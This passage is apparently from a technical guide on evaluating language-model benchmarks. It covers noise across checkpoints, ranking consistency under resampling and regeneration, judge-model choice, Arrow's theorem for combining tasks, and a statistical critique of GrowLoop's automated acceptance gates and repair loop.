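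Requiring intervals not to overlap is stricter than an ordinary significance test. For two independent scores with equally wide intervals, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Some pairs of models with overlapping intervals therefore differ significantly, especially if the models answered the same cases and can be compared with a paired test.

### Signal and noise during training

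Adding cases does not remove noise that comes from the model itself. During training, developers save versions of a model called checkpoints, and its score can rise and fall from one to the next. On ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC, scores for the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters varied over a range of 1.7 points. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied how this noise affects the common practice of choosing training data for a large model by testing the options on small ones.

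They define signal and noise as

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last checkpoints / mean score of those checkpoints.

The formulas for signal and noise both divide by a mean, so the two means largely cancel in the signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio therefore mostly avoids the Discriminability Score's bias towards hard sets.

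The experiment used models trained on 25 datasets. For each benchmark, the researchers ranked the datasets using small models of 60 to 750 million parameters, then checked how many pairs kept the same order with models of a billion parameters. They measured signal across the 25 small models and noise over each model's last five checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in the share of pairs that kept their order (R² = 0.626). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted that share.

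It makes sense that a benchmark needs both widely spread scores and low noise. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had little noise but closely spaced scores, while ARC Challenge had widely spread scores but a lot of noise. A two-point difference is informative on a benchmark where checkpoints vary by half a point, but nearly useless where they vary by three.

Heineman and colleagues then tried to improve the ratio. Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% on an average of 30 benchmarks. Replacing pass/fail scores with bits per byte had a larger effect. This continuous measure is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6, and the share of pairs ordered correctly using models with 150 million parameters rose from 51%,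 about chance, to 90%. Models this small solve too few of the problems for pass/fail scores to separate them.

The continuous measure loses some validity because a model can assign the correct answer a high probability without being able to work it out. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models often don't provide.

The researchers also found that a smaller set can work better than a larger one. Sixteen of MMLU's subjects had a higher ratio than the full benchmark, and using only those subjects raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by 2.6 percentage points. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about seven of MMLU's 57 subjects would be on both lists by chance.

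The ratio is easiest for developers to use, because they have the checkpoints. Someone testing a finished commercial model usually has only one version, so they would have to measure noise another way, such as with repeated runs. The experiment does not show whether a ratio calculated that way would predict rankings equally well.

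## Whether the ranking stays the same

A set can separate every pair of models today and put them in a different order tomorrow, after a change of cases or of scoring. Evaluators use the name ranking consistency for four comparisons, which differ in what changes:

| Kind | Rankings compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Random draws from the same cases | Average tau between draws, or between each draw and the full set |
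| Regeneration | Fresh sets made by the same process | (1 + average tau) / 2 |
| Agreement between benchmarks | The set and each similar benchmark | Average tau over those benchmarks |
| Agreement case by case | Each single case and an order fixed beforehand | Average tau over the cases |

A set can do well on one of these and badly on another, and all four can be high for a set that measures the wrong thing. For example, if a scoring program rewards long answers regardless of content, the wordiest model will rank first on every resample and every regenerated set. If other benchmarks use the same program, their rankings will agree too.

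### Agreement case by case

In the six-case table, the order fixed beforehand is ABCD. Cases 2, 3 and 4 each have a tau of +1, because every pair of models they separate is in that order. Case 5 has a tau of −1, because D beats the other three. Cases 1 and 6 separate no pairs, so the formula gives 0/0 and tau is undefined.

Tau averages 0.5 over the four cases that have one, or 0.33 if the tester counts the other two as zero. With tau-b, the variant that adjusts for ties, the same four cases average 0.38. A pass/fail case can't exceed a tau-b of 0.82 on four models, since at least two pairs always tie. The average of 0.7 that Lin and colleagues require is easier to reach with graded marks, which produce fewer ties.

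A set can rank models correctly even if this average is low. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 60% of the cases on which they differ, so the average tau for that pair is 0.2. Over 400 such cases, the stronger model leads by 80 on average, about four standard deviations, so the totals almost always have the right order.

### Resampling the cases

The usual resampling test is the bootstrap. The tester draws as many cases as the set contains, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then ranks the models on that draw and repeats the process thousands of times. Qian and colleagues define stability as the average tau between the rankings from all pairs of draws.

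The small table does poorly on this test. A's lead over B depends entirely on case 4, so they tie in the third of draws that leave it out. C and D each beat the other in 36% of draws and tie in the rest.

A single tau doesn't show which places in a ranking are secure. *TraceDance* (2026), which describes a system for building agent tests from records of real use, reports a range of ranks for each of nine models over 5,000 resamples. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of them. The next four models stayed within places 2 to 5 and the last four within places 6 to 9, so the results support ranking the three groups but not the models within the lower two. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) obtains such ranges from pairwise significance tests. If one of nine models is significantly worse than two of the others and significantly better than five, its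 rank is third or fourth.

A set of cases easily passes the resampling test when the models' scores are far apart. Suppose four models score 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on 100 cases, and neighbouring models get different results on 40% of the cases. Each 20-point gap is 3.3 standard errors, so almost no resample reverses a pair. Now suppose the scores are 62%, 61%, 60% and 59%, and each pair of models gets different results on 20% of the cases. Resamples then reverse neighbouring models about 40% of the time, and the average tau with the original ranking is about 0.29. Adding four much weaker, widely spaced models would raise the average tau to about 0.85 on the same cases, because 22 of the 28 pairs would then be easy to order. A tester who cares about the leading models should therefore calculate tau for those models alone.

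The size of the draw matters too. Some testers draw a share f of the cases without replacement and compare the result with the full set. Because the two share cases, the subset's average score varies around the full set's average by only

√((1 − f) / f)

times the real sampling error of the full set. For a draw of 80% this factor is √(0.2/0.8), or 0.5, so the test shows half of the real error. A draw of 50% gives a factor of 1, which is the right size.

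*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which presents a knowledge benchmark of 899 questions, reports results for three sizes of subsample. If the draws were without replacement, as the term suggests, the apparent gain in stability from larger draws is what the formula predicts:

| Share drawn | Apparent error as a share of real error | Tau for the top ten | First place unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
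| 50% | 100% | 0.89 | 94% |
| 70% | 65% | 0.93 | 98% |
| 90% | 33% | 0.97 | 100% |

Even the top row, which is the most realistic, compares a sample with the full set. Two new sets would agree less with each other, because both contain sampling error. *BenchBrowser* (2026) therefore reports agreement between two independent subsamples separately from agreement between a subsample and the full set. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, a random selection of cases agreed with the full benchmarks at a tau of 0.91, while resamples agreed with one another at only 0.59, though differences in sample size may explain part of the gap.

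The tester also has to decide what to resample. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares three schemes on a benchmark of software tasks. The leading tier contained 13 models when tasks were resampled individually, 12 when they were resampled within each software repository, and 4 when whole repositories were resampled. Grouping can also separate fewer models, as it did when Kotawala accounted for the subjects in MMLU-Pro.

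No scheme of this kind tests whether the ranking depends on the scoring method. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) rescored models on cybersecurity benchmarks with a standardised procedure. In 35 cases, a model moved three or more places, and each move kept its direction in at least 97.7% of resamples. On one benchmark, MMLU-CS, the new ranking correlated negatively with the original. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites an estimate that ordinary standard errors are 40% to 60% too small because they leave out variation between judges and phrasings.

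### Making the set again

Regeneration is a harder test, because the new set contains new cases. For SSP-Bench, Deniz and colleagues ran the generating process three times with different random seeds, which changed the subtopics, the source searches and the wording. They rescale tau to run from 0 to 1, so that the result is the share of model pairs that keep their order:

| Test | Stability | Average tau |
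|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.978 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.966 | 0.93 |
| Over-refusal | 0.927 | 0.85 |
| Hallucination | 0.868 | 0.74 |

The hallucination figure means that about 13% of pairs swap order between runs, which is unsurprising because most of the scores are close. The privacy figure is weaker evidence of a consistent ranking, because those runs fill fixed templates with different invented personal details and so change much less than runs that write new questions.

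The researchers also replaced the small models that guide the difficulty of new cases with stronger ones. The resulting safety ranking agreed with the original at a tau of 0.93, and the hallucination ranking at 0.97. The hallucination rankings agreed better after this change than between ordinary runs, which is odd but may be due to chance, since there were so few runs.

The rescaling causes a problem when Deniz and colleagues combine stability with discrimination, the share of model pairs more than one point apart. They use the harmonic mean, 2 × stability × discrimination / (stability + discrimination), so that a set that fails on either property scores near zero. But a set that ranks models at random has a tau of about 0, which gives it a stability of 0.5. If it separates every pair, its combined score is 0.67.

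Regenerating the set can't reveal a fault in the generation process. If the generator applies the wrong definition of a harmful request, all three sets will contain the same mistake.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

A comparison with benchmarks from other makers might reveal such a fault. Qian and colleagues' measure, Cross-Benchmark Ranking Consistency, is the average tau between a benchmark's ranking and those of the other benchmarks in its domain:

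consistency = Σ tau(benchmark, peer) / number of peers.

Their 15 benchmarks fall into three equal domains, so each has four peers. They call a value above 0.7 high. They also combine the measure with the Discriminability Score and the inversion score into an overall quality score:

| Benchmark | Average tau with peers | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.51 |
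| SIQA | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| OmniMath | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| ARC | 0.79 | 0.65 |

AIME 2024's ranking agrees least with those of its peers, but it has the highest quality score of the 15 benchmarks. The low agreement may be noise, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. A ranking that changes from one resample to the next can't agree closely with other rankings, so a tester should check its stability under resampling before looking for another explanation.

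Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge benchmarks is circular. To address this, they chose widely used benchmarks, averaged over several of them, and added two measures that need no reference benchmark.

Their own results cast doubt on the first two parts of this reply. They conclude that SIQA, a widely used benchmark, has inherent design issues, yet it counts as a full peer of ARC and reaches a "high" consistency of 0.73. Averaging removes errors that differ between benchmarks but keeps shared ones. The domains are also broad. The four peers of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, include a test of emotional intelligence and two tests of instruction-following.

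The circularity in the consistency measure does little harm to the quality score, which also includes the other two measures. Qian and colleagues halve the range of consistency before giving it a weight of 0.3, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.79 changes the score by only 0.04.

Another result suggests that a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks is a poor guide to whether to keep it. The ranking from only the two most consistent benchmarks agreed with the full ranking at a tau of just 0.62. Dropping so many benchmarks would lower agreement anyway, but two representative ones should have done better.

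The measure is least suitable for a benchmark that tests something new, because its rankings should differ from those of older benchmarks. Deniz and colleagues, whose new safety test revealed construct mixing on an older leaderboard, treat such disagreement as a reason to investigate. If it appears only in certain groups of tests, they suspect a problem with how the benchmark was built. If it appears everywhere, they suspect that the models have real weaknesses on new prompts.

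### Unequal preparation

Benchmarks for the same skill may also rank models differently because some models have had more training relevant to one of them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this by giving every model the same preparation. The study covered 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. Before evaluating a model on a benchmark, they fine-tuned it on that benchmark's training examples and used separate validation data to choose the best version.

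The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ordered differently fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The average tau for NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark that had looked like an outlier, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

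Fine-tuning might create this agreement artificially, for instance by teaching every model the answer format. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence against this by measuring how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. For models without instruction training, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78. This suggests that the agreement reflects something the models already had, though the average tau was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models.

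The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as too many models failing to improve, and these might have shown less agreement. Also, unlike an ordinary test, the method estimates how good a model could become after training for a task. This helps a developer choose a model to adapt, but someone who will use a model as it is needs to know its present performance, including any advantage from practice.

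The shared ranking may mostly reflect general capability. After fine-tuning, commonsense benchmarks agreed more with question-answering benchmarks (0.81) than with one another (0.76). A single statistical factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rose with the computing power used to train the models.

Many benchmarks have no training examples, and outsiders can't fine-tune some commercial models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training examples by using reinforcement learning at test time. The method also brought the GSM8K and MathQA rankings closer together, and it largely preserved two rankings that already agreed.

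### Changing the judge

A ranking may change if a different model judges the answers. The effect was small in SSP-Bench when Deniz and colleagues rescored the safety answers with a second judge. The two rankings had a tau of 0.86, and no model moved more than two places.

It is harder to say which judge is best. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 judge models with reference labels on three benchmarks. It ranked the judges, not the models they scored, by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The published table shows eleven judges moving at least four places between benchmarks, although the paper's discussion gives the number as ten. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench.

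Most of the disagreement involves MT-Bench. The published kappas give these values of tau:

| Benchmarks compared | Tau |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench and JudgeBench | 0.37 |
| MT-Bench and RewardBench | 0.34 |
| JudgeBench and RewardBench | 0.73 |

Norman and colleagues offer two explanations for the change in ranking. MT-Bench labels record which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench labels record which answer was correct. The judges' kappas also span only 0.14 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.60 on JudgeBench, so small differences in kappa on MT-Bench cause large changes of rank. A tester choosing a judge should use a benchmark whose labels resemble the judgements the judge will make.

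In the same study, Qwen 3 8B was a stable but biased judge. It almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same pair of answers again, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Repeating the test would not reveal this bias, but showing each pair in both orders did. Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

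### Diverse tasks and Arrow's theorem

Even with a fixed judge and fixed cases, the overall ranking depends on how the tester combines the results from different tasks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which tasks are voters and models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others use only each task's ranking and order the models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins.

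Win rates have a surprising weakness, which Zhang and Hardt illustrate with nine tasks and three models, here called X, Y and Z. A fourth model, W, then joins:

| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 5–7 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 8–9 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Before W is added, X and Y tie with 10 wins each and Z has 7. W loses to Y on all nine tasks but to X on only six. Y therefore leads X by 19 wins to 16, even though their order has not changed on any task.

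The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. With three or more candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It turns every possible combination of rankings into one consistent overall ranking.
- If every voter puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order those two.
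- No single voter always decides the result.

Win rates violate the third condition. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, but a task whose scores vary widely can dominate an average, as the moderation tests did on the safety leaderboard.

Zhang and Hardt measured how much this matters in practice. Their measure of diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and about 1 when the rankings are unrelated. Their measure of sensitivity is the largest share of model pairs whose order an "irrelevant" change can reverse. To test win rates, they add lower-ranked models to a comparison of the top fifth. To test averages, they replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should preserve their order.

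Rankings were more sensitive to changes on more diverse benchmarks. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for benchmarks that rank models by average score and 0.61 for those that rank by win rate. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard of six varied tasks with a diversity of 0.82, the worst change reversed 54% of model pairs, for a Kendall's tau of −0.08 with the original ranking. On GLUE, a set of nine similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16, the worst change reversed 11%.

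For averages, the trade-off follows largely from arithmetic. Randomising a task's answers amounts to giving that task less weight, and the weights affect the ranking only when tasks disagree. The test is also severe, because it searches for the most damaging change and can randomise 99% of a task's answers. With at least half of the answers intact, the worst change to OpenLLM reversed the order of 13% of model pairs, which is still enough to matter to someone choosing among the leading models.

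Some of the measured diversity may be noise, because OpenLLM's panel consisted of the top 100 of several thousand models, and tasks will often rank nearly equal models differently. But broad coverage also makes real differences between tasks more likely, and removing tasks to get a steadier ranking would defeat the purpose of that coverage. The tester can instead justify and publish the weights, and show how the ranking changes under other reasonable choices.

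### When rankings can be combined

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) questions Arrow's first condition. A benchmark only has to handle the combinations of rankings that actually occur, which often have some structure, and not every possible combination. The voters in the study are metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, but the mathematics also applies when the voters are tasks.

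They combine rankings by pairwise majority, which puts X above Y if more voters prefer X. Adding W can't change that result. The danger is a cycle. In the nine-task example, X beats Y on six tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five, so there is no consistent order. Any one of three conditions rules out cycles:

- Single-peaked rankings: the models can be arranged along a line, such as from small to large, so that each voter has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. With three models, this means that at least one of them is never ranked last.
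- Group-separable rankings: any collection of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each voter puts one group entirely above the other. Voters may differ on which group is better.
- Near-consensus: no two voters disagree about more than one pair of models.

The first two conditions also require an odd number of voters, at least three. The nine tasks meet none of the three conditions.

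The researchers tested the idea on HELM's results for MMLU, using 83 sets of models, most with three to five members, and six metrics. These are the shares of cases in which a combination of three metrics had the stated property:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | No cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82% | 88% | 99.94% |
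| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 40% | 54% | 81% |

The top two rows are less encouraging than they look because the four accuracy metrics all check whether an answer matches the key, so they nearly always agree. Two of them can outvote any efficiency metric, and when they do, the majority ranking is little more than an accuracy ranking. The bottom row is a better test of combining different aims, and about one profile in five in that row has a cycle.

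On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent majority ranking, which 40 of the datasets had. For the other 40, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other model. Such a model existed on 21 of them. If there is none, the tester can take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose from that group according to the purpose of the evaluation. This narrowed the choice on 18 of the remaining 19 datasets.

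A consistent ranking can still change when the questions change. The researchers resampled the MMLU questions wherever the majority ranking for accuracy, running time and output length had been consistent. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of resamples on average, but the complete order stayed the same in only 76%.

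## An automated acceptance gate, step by step

A tester who can measure coverage, difficulty, discriminability and ranking consistency can also set a minimum for each, called an acceptance gate, and have a program check whether a case set is ready for use. GrowLoop, which Lin and colleagues developed in 2026 at Amap, Alibaba's mapping company, is a complete example. It writes cases, runs models on them, checks the results against five gates and repairs the set until it passes all five.

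### Models, judge and scores

Four models reply to each of GrowLoop's 500 generated conversations, which test how human-like a chatbot's replies are. Lin and colleagues fixed the expected order of the models beforehand:

| Tier | Model | Average score | Replies with a fatal fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.5 | 12.8% |
| Good | Qwen3.5-Plus | 58.1 | 23.4% |
| Medium | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 46.5 | 34.9% |
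| Bad | Qwen3-80B-A3B | 22.6 | 64.7% |

The judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scores each reply against a rubric. It first checks for fatal faults, such as unsafe advice or a claim to feel physical pain, and gives zero to any reply that has one. It rates the other replies from 1 to 5 on up to 18 dimensions, such as length and empathy. The score is the weighted average of these ratings multiplied by 20, so a reply without a fatal fault gets at least 20.

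AI agents wrote the rubric from 50 conversations with four replies each. Three experts had rated these 200 replies and agreed on every one. The agents compared the judge's ratings with the experts', found which criteria caused the disagreements and revised them. With the final rubric, the judge agreed with the experts on 86% of the replies.

### The five gates

| Property | Measure | Gate | Result |
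|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Diversity score, from 0 to 100 | at least 55 | 72.3 |
| Ranking consistency | Average tau between each case's ranking and the expected order | at least 0.7 | 0.713 |
| Discriminability | Smallest Cliff's delta between neighbouring tiers | at least 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Discriminability | Smallest gap in average score between neighbouring tiers | at least 5 | 11.4 |
| Difficulty calibration | Best model's average score | 60 to 75 | 69.5 |

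A delta of 0.32 means a reply from the stronger of two neighbouring models beats a reply from the weaker one about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Lin and colleagues describe five points as the smallest gap that remains despite variation in the judge's scores when it rescores the replies. If the best model averaged more than 75, the set would have too little headroom. Lin and colleagues take an average below 60 as a sign that cases are too hard or broken.

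The gate on the gap adds little because the gate on delta is much stricter. The finished set has a delta of 0.33 and a gap of 11.4 points, so a similar set that barely passes on delta will have a gap far above 5 points.

Fatal faults account for most of the gap between the top two models, and the set passes at least two of the gates only because of the judge's all-or-nothing verdicts on such faults. Dividing each model's average by its share of replies without a fatal fault gives its average on those replies alone, which is about 80 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 76 for Qwen3.5-Plus. By that measure, the best model would be above the 60–75 band and its lead would be under 5 points.

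### Why every gate has to pass

GrowLoop admits a set only if it passes all five gates. A weighted average with a single threshold would be simpler, but it could let a high value on one property make up for a failure on another, as with AIME 2024's high overall score in Benchmark².

The harmonic mean that Deniz and colleagues use gives zero to a benchmark that fails completely on one property, but it still lets a high score on one property partly offset a low score on another. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.95 have about the same harmonic mean as two scores of 0.74. Only a separate gate for each property prevents this.

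Software releases provide a real case in which an average would have hidden a failure. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes release gates for a marketing assistant built from several AI agents. After each change to the main code, a program runs the assistant on a bank of test questions and checks five measures:

| Measure | Gate | First run |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | at least 80% | 100% |
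| Context kept over several turns | at least 90% | 100% |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 97% |
| Sources cited where needed | at least 80% | 50% |
| Response time (95th percentile) | under 15 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

The four percentages average 86.8, slightly above their thresholds' average of 86.3. A rule that compared only these averages could have released an assistant that failed to cite a source in half the answers that needed one. The separate gates blocked this build and the next, which had the same problem.

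In Maiorano's system, a build that passes every gate goes forward, one that falls below 70% of any threshold goes back, and any other waits for a person to review it. Over 38 runs, 36 builds went forward, none waited, and two went back, both because they failed the gate on sources. Maiorano shows that these two would have passed without that gate, but this is true by definition, because the same gate had identified them as bad. The published pseudocode has a mistake that shows why a gate needs testing too. It rejects any value below 70% of its threshold, including response time, where lower is better, so it would reject the fastest builds. The reported decisions don't have this error.

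Maiorano's gates test an application, while GrowLoop's test a case set, so a failure calls for a different response. When an application fails, its developers should repair it, because replacing the failed questions would hide the fault. GrowLoop replaces questions by design, so it needs another safeguard against meaningless passes.

Separate gates also make good sets fail more often, because the measurements are noisy. A good set with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent gates would pass all five only 59% of the time.

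### The repair loop

When a set fails a gate, GrowLoop sorts the weak cases by severity. It replaces structurally broken cases, adjusts borderline ones and makes small changes to those that nearly pass. Cases with a negative tau have priority. GrowLoop accepts a new case only if none of the gate measures gets worse.

In the six-case table, the loop would start with case 5, which only model D, the weakest, passes. Replacing it with a copy of case 3 would change the models' totals from 4, 3, 2 and 2 to 5, 4, 2 and 1, and raise the average tau of the cases that separate any models from 0.5 to 1. The loop would make this replacement whether case 5 had a wrong answer key or model D was really better at something.

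The 500-case set took five rounds. The best model's average entered its band first, then delta passed its threshold, and tau passed only in the fifth round. By then, GrowLoop was replacing about a quarter as many cases per round as at the start. All three measures improved steadily, but this is weak evidence that the method works, because the acceptance rule doesn't allow them to get worse.

Lin and colleagues also tested versions of GrowLoop with parts removed. The full system has an agent review each case, monitors diversity between batches, and uses feedback from earlier rounds.

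| Version | Average tau | Normalised entropy | Cases on which the best model got full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.713 | 0.97 | 10% |
| Reviewer only | 0.48 | 0.78 | 15% |
| Diversity monitoring only | 0.42 | 0.95 | 18% |
| None of the three | 0.28 | 0.60 | over 25% |

They conclude that all three parts are necessary, but the experiment can't establish this because it didn't test any version with two parts or with only the feedback. The feedback uses results from earlier rounds to steer new cases, so it could account for most of the rise in tau by itself.

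The set also may not have needed an average tau of 0.7. An average of 0.42 over 500 cases is far above chance, and the total scores would probably still have ranked the four models in the expected order.

Lin and colleagues write that hand-written sets of comparable size cannot pass all five gates, because individual authors rely on a few types of trap. This claim is untested. The appendix that compares the two kinds of case gives no gate values for hand-written ones, only ticks and crosses for five qualities, such as natural rhythm and gradual traps. It also uses the 50 human seed conversations rather than a hand-written set of 500. The explanation mainly concerns the diversity gate, and a team of authors with a quota for each type of trap might avoid the problem.

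### Margins smaller than the sampling error

GrowLoop compares each measure with its threshold as if the measure were exact. But a different 500 conversations from the same process would give slightly different values. For two models with n scores each, the standard error of Cliff's delta is roughly

√(2 / (3n)),

which is about 0.036 for 500 scores. The 95% confidence interval around 0.33 therefore runs from about 0.26 to 0.40, so the result cannot be told from the threshold of 0.32. If the true value were exactly 0.32, about half of all fresh sets would fail. It would take about 17,500 cases to show that a delta of 0.33 is really above 0.32. The formula treats the two models' scores as independent. Because both models answer the same cases, the real error may be somewhat smaller, but it would have to be several times smaller to change the conclusion.

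The margin on tau is also too small. Lin and colleagues report that 91.2% of cases had a positive tau. The standard error would be smallest, at 0.010, if the positive values were all equal and the other 8.8% were all zero. The result is therefore at most 1.3 standard errors above the threshold.

Fatal faults cause most of the variation in scores, so the published averages and fault rates are enough for a rough estimate of the other errors. The standard error is about 2 points for the gap between the top two models and 1.3 points for the best model's average. A stricter tester could require the confidence bound, not just the measured value, to pass:

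| Measure | Gate | Result | 95% bound | Passes on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tau | at least 0.7 | 0.713 | 0.697 or lower | no |
| Smallest delta | at least 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 | no |
| Smallest gap | at least 5 | 11.4 | 8 | yes |
| Best model's average | 60 to 75 | 69.5 | 67 to 72 | yes |

Lin and colleagues resampled 80% of the cases 1,000 times and found the four models in the expected order every time. This result was nearly certain in advance because the smallest gap was almost six standard errors wide. Counting how many of the 1,000 samples passed all five gates would have been more informative.

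Because neighbouring tiers are 11 to 24 points apart, the results also provide little evidence about how well the set separates close rivals. With a standard error of 2 points, a set of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5.5 points, so it can't reliably rank two models that differ by 2 or 3.

### Repairing until the gates pass

Confidence bounds cannot correct for choosing cases by their results. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each pass any case at random half the time. Of 100 cases, about 25 favour A, 25 favour B and 50 don't separate them. A tester who expects A to be stronger replaces the 25 cases that favour B. About six of the new cases favour A and six favour B. After this single round of replacement, A wins about 31 cases and B wins 6, a 25-point lead that disappears if both models answer the same 100 cases again.

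GrowLoop's cases are much less random than this, so the effect should be smaller, but the published results don't show by how much. The final values come from the same four models that guided the repairs. A better test would be to generate new conversations with the lessons from all five rounds and calculate the gates once, with no repairs. A tau that stayed near 0.7 would mean GrowLoop had learned to write better cases, while a fall towards the 0.4 to 0.5 of the reduced versions would mean most of the gain had come from discarding cases that disagreed with the expected order.

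According to Lin and colleagues' appendix, GrowLoop prioritises replacing cases that reverse the order of the tiers, and it uses the smallest Cliff's delta between neighbouring tiers to decide whether to undo a replacement. This contradicts their statement that no component of GrowLoop optimises for that order.

Their defence against circularity is that the order comes from public benchmarks, not from GrowLoop's own scores. Four of the five gates depend on this order. They argue that a set that measured no real difference in capability would fail the gates on tau, delta and the gap. This answers the objection that the tiers might come from the same scores they are used to check. It would also be a good argument for an unrepaired set. But in the example of the two equal models, the repairs create a large gap even though the order is external.

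### Whether the order is right

The defence also assumes that the external order is correct for the behaviour being tested, but one model can be better than another at mathematics and worse at casual conversation.

The order of the bottom two models is doubtful even on general benchmarks. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops both, compares Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 on 24 benchmarks. The smaller model is behind on 19, level on one and ahead on four:

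| Benchmark | 80B model | 235B model |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.6 | 51.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (open-ended requests) | 82.7 | 79.2 |
| WritingBench (writing) | 87.3 | 85.2 |

LiveBench is one of the two sources Lin and colleagues cite for their order. Arena-Hard and WritingBench are arguably closer to conversation than most benchmarks on which the larger model wins. The comparison may not be exact, because GrowLoop doesn't specify which version of the 235B model it used.

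GrowLoop nevertheless puts these two models 23.9 points apart, the largest gap in its ranking. The 80B model may really be much worse at human-like conversation, but the repairs may also have favoured cases it fails, or the judge may mark down its style. Experts rated 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's replies as good and only 15% of the 80B model's, which gives some support to the two ends of the ranking but doesn't settle the order in between.

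*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses a reference that depends less on one assumption. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, it combines the results of the other seven into a reference ranking. It then removes cases from the benchmark at difficulty levels that have too many, and checks whether the benchmark's ranking moves closer to the reference. Difficulty determines which cases are removed, so better agreement is a fairer test here than in GrowLoop. The reference can still contain errors that all the benchmarks share. For human-like conversation, ratings by people would be a more direct reference.

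### One judge for every step

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also has several roles. The agents tuned the rubric to its ratings, its scores determined which conversations to replace, and it produced the final results. If it has a bias that the experts don't share, such as towards very short replies, the repairs will favour conversations where that bias produces the expected order.

There is good evidence that the judge often agrees with people. Three experts rated all four replies to 178 of the generated conversations, and they agreed on the rating of 364 of the 712 replies. Lin and colleagues formed 355 pairs from those 364 replies and asked which reply in each pair was better or whether they tied. The judge matched the experts on 78% of the pairs, against 58% for the best alternative method. The other 348 replies couldn't be used for this test because the experts disagreed on them.

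A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts on 83.6% of the 200 replies used to develop the rubric. But Lin and colleagues don't report gate values based on its scores or on the experts' ratings of the 712 replies. Gate values based on the experts' ratings would test the order and the gaps without any judge model.

### Checks on single cases

GrowLoop's reviewing agent checks whether each conversation is a sound test before it reaches the five gates, which don't check for this. Tasks with verifiable answers allow stricter checks.

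Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench++*, turn past changes to open-source software into programming cases. A model gets the description of a fault or a missing feature, and the project's own tests check its solution. Each case goes through four checks:

1. A program builds the software environment three times and drops the case if any build fails.
2. It runs the tests on the known correct solution three times and drops the case if the results differ.
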